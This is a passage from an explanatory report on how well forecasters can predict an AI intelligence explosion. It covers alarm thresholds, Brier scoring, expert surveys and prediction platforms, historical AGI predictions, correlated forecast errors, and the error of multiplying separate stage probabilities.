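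*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This threshold would cause few false alarms, but it could be met too late. On the accelerating curve at the start of this section, the pace reaches five times its original level after 13.3 months. Sustaining that pace for the required three months would leave about ten days before the model breaks down. If the pace only had to average five times the trend over three months, the threshold would be met about two months before that point.

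A threshold of twice the trend would give much more warning, since the curve reaches that pace after 8.3 months. It would also cause more false alarms, so it makes sense only if the first response, such as a closer investigation, takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Even then, the alarm can come late. When METR published its view that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, those models were nearly four months old.

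## How much can forecasters know?

Governments and companies need forecasts as well as measurements, because by the time measurements showed an intelligence explosion, it might be too late to prepare. A growth model can show what would follow if r were above 1, and company data give some idea of whether it is. A forecaster weighs both, allows for things that neither covers, such as a war or a new law, and states a probability. This takes judgement, which people normally test by scoring many forecasts against what happened.

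The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and one who gave it 8% scores 0.85. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.04 and 0.006. Averages over hundreds of questions show which forecaster is better, but an intelligence explosion is a single question. With the same two forecasts, an explosion would favour the first forecaster by odds of only 2.5 to 1 (20 ÷ 8), and no explosion would favour the second by 1.15 to 1 (92 ÷ 80).

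Forecasters also might not survive to receive their scores. Traders who expected an explosion to end in human extinction would have no reason to bet on it, because they could never spend their winnings, so the price in a prediction market would understate the probability.

### Surveys, platforms, trends and scenarios

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the text, and the human authors directed and checked it. AGI forecasts are far more common than forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and they are relevant because AGI could presumably do AI research.

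| Method | How it works | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Ask many AI researchers for dates or probabilities. | 2047 (survey in 2023) | Answers change with the wording. |
| Prediction platform | Combine forecasts from people who compete for accuracy. | About 2033 (early 2026) | Questions need narrow criteria, which are easier to meet. |
| Computing model | Estimate when computers will match the brain, or how fast AI will speed up research. | About 2050 (made in 2020), or about 2030 with newer data | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. |
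| Trend extrapolation | Extend a measured curve. | AI does week-long tasks between late 2026 and the late 2020s. | It can't predict a break in the trend. |
| Scenario | Describe one possible course of events in detail. | AI takes over AI research in 2027. | It covers only one path. |

The forecasts in the first three rows have all moved earlier. In 2020, for example, the median date for AGI on the platform Metaculus was about 2070. Sarma and colleagues consider this shared direction meaningful but give specific dates their lowest rating for robustness.

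A scenario is a forecast in a different sense from the others. Each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly, so a long scenario is almost certainly wrong somewhere. But writing one requires making the steps fit together, and readers can compare the dated steps with events.

### Ninety-five old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They expected experts to do badly, because people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and hardly anyone who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback.

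The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check it during the predictor's career. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

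The study's best-known result, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently identified experts using a column about the method behind each prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

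Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. So the groups probably do differ, although the data are sparse and don't show which is right. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the mistaken result in 2026, ten years after Grace corrected it.

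When checked, these predictions did not fit the Maes–Garreau law, a popular suspicion that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, named the law partly after the AI researcher Pattie Maes. She had reportedly found that colleagues who predicted mind uploading expected it around their own seventieth birthdays, but nobody kept her data.

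Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a predictor's age and the predicted wait for AI. The law implies that older people should expect a much shorter wait. AI Impacts adds that a wish to escape death should influence predictions of uploading or a singularity more than predictions of human-level AI. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion could therefore still be biased by that wish.

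### How recent forecasts have done

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In 2022 it asked 169 participants about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI questions, and experts 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given 2.3%.

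The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because better language models helped with all of them.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a set of hard programming problems. Their median forecast was that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast therefore looks about five years too late, though the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

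In spring 2026, experts predicted that the longest AI time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts were about right or fairly close on four benchmarks, including one for AI research tasks. On a fifth, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had expected the test to be hard and hadn't extrapolated from the existing trend.

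In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters on average failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends. Extending trends is a good way to predict next year's benchmark scores, but it helps little with an intelligence explosion, because the question there is whether the trend will change.

### AI 2027 and the speed-up of 2026

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion. In early 2026 its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a milestone the scenario reaches in two years would take about three. People who grade their own predictions can be generous, but few forecasters in this field publish predictions detailed enough to grade.

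Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that in 2026 he and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their estimates to earlier dates. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but it also lets critics and admirers quote different dates.

After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the blogger Zvi judged that events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*. This doesn't contradict the *AI 2027* team's grading, which covered many measures for 2025, while Zvi looked at how much faster one company's progress was by October 2026.

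Forecasts of that speed-up were mostly too low. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to go 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration but then estimated a doubling at Anthropic.

Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much. METR's figure includes causes other than AI, and it describes October, when the speed-up was probably larger than its average for the year. METR also considers 1.3 possible, which is the top of Greenblatt's range. Even a forecast about the present can be difficult to score when the measurement is this uncertain.

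### What would change forecasters' minds?

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether growth in effective compute (computing power and better algorithms combined) would become three times as fast. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

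The participants then had to suppose that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Under that condition, the two groups' medians were 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR had therefore found an observation that would settle most of their disagreement.

Oddly, the condition hardly changed the experts' forecasts. A consistent person's overall forecast is the average of their forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Someone whose forecast moves only from 20% to 20.5% under the condition must think either that the condition is almost certain to hold or that it barely matters. Group medians don't have to follow this rule, because each median can come from a different person. With only eight experts, one or two answers could also decide the result.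 METR calls the results only suggestive and says that some participants may have understood the questions differently.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about events such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in one year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for all of these events, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Asking them to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Most experts thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, but the superforecasters were divided about that. The superforecasters also expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

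### Does skill carry over?

People who forecast well over short ranges may not be good at predicting unprecedented events, so we can't simply ask those with the best records. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

This shows that listening only to the most accurate participants would have changed the long-term forecast very little. It doesn't show that skill fails to carry over to long-term forecasts, because nobody yet knows whose long-term views are correct. The measure of skill was also rough, with only 38 questions and hardly any difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters.

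A program that always predicted no change did well in the tournament, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Forecasters who trust the status quo and the record of similar past cases will therefore score well in ordinary years, but the same habit would mislead them in the year an explosion began. A forecaster who always expects a break with the past will be wrong nearly every year.

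Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers understand the technology but may be poor forecasters, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but know less about the technology. There is no evidence on how much weight each group's forecasts should get.

### The wording can matter more than the evidence

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others forecast when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so consistent answers should be close together, but these were 69 years apart. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and not adoption, so the gap can't be explained by Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that the occupation question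 also requires companies to adopt the machines.

Forecasts that use different definitions may only appear to disagree. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. They gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and their median date, assuming it does, was 2050. The Metaculus date of about 2033 is for a lower standard, so one person could accept both dates.

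The institute's question also resolves by opinion. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they are predicting one another's judgement as well as the technology.

A similar question has already caused confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress. It first reported the answers as probabilities. But someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" would answer 30%, while seeing no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

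### Many forecasters, few sources

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, markets and models all show it. That would be right if the methods were independent, but they share sources. *AI 2027*, for instance, originally used METR's time horizon to predict when AI would take over coding, as *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains. People who answer surveys or use Metaculus can see the same METR charts. If the time horizon exaggerates what AI can do in real work, many of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

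A commenter on *How We're Predicting AI* had the impression that early predictors rarely cited each other and that many of the dates they gave were individual guesses.

Statisticians have a formula for the effect of shared errors. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have an average correlation of ρ (rho) with one another, their average forecast is only as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

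n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred forecasters give about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and a thousand still give about as much as 3.3. A larger survey mainly reduces individual errors, not shared ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for forecasts about AI, but the 2022 tournament suggests that shared errors are substantial, because experts and superforecasters both gave low probabilities to the progress that followed.

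Forecasts can also influence the outcome. Gordon Moore called Moore's law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Similarly, a forecast of AGI in 2030 could attract investment that helps bring it about, or alarm a government into preventing it.

### Multiplying the stages

Forecasters often break an explosion into stages and multiply the probabilities. This is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose an explosion requires three things:

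1. AI can do all AI research by 2035.
2. The returns to research effort, r, are above 1.
3. A shortage of chips for experiments doesn't stop progress.

Suppose also that a forecaster thinks AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard for machines. If it is easy, each condition has an 80% chance of being met, and if it is hard, each has a 20% chance. Each condition on its own then has a 50% chance.

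| Condition | Probability taken separately | Probability if the earlier ones are met |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | 50% | 50% |
| r is above 1 | 50% | 68% |
| Chips don't stop progress | 50% | 76% |
| All three | 12.5% | 26% |

Multiplying the separate probabilities gives half the right answer, because it ignores that success at one stage is evidence that the next will succeed too. If AI can do all the research, the chance that research is easy for machines rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that r is above 1 is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

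The error grows with the number of stages. With six such stages, the separate probabilities multiply to 1.6%, but the right answer is 13%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. The simple product can also be too high. If a government would shut down AI research as soon as machines could do all of it, success at the first stage would make the later ones less likely.

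### What stated probabilities are good for

Despite these problems, disagreements are easier to see when forecasters give numbers. In a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups could have said that there was "some risk", which would have hidden the difference between their estimates, a factor of about 170.

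Forecasters can also check predictions about intermediate steps. Nobody can yet check the panel's date of 2050 for AGI, but the same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Going from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Even at seven months per doubling, the slowest of METR's estimates, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. If it does, the experts will have a reason to reconsider 2050 as well, and if it takes until 2030, people who extrapolated the trend will have to explain why it slowed.

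Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing such checks in advance. In one of their examples, planners would revise their assumptions about distant dates if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's index of AI-led work was 26% in August 2026, though Anthropic may define automation differently. Two people who disagree about an intelligence explosion could each write down what they expect the index to be in August 2027 and what result would change their minds.
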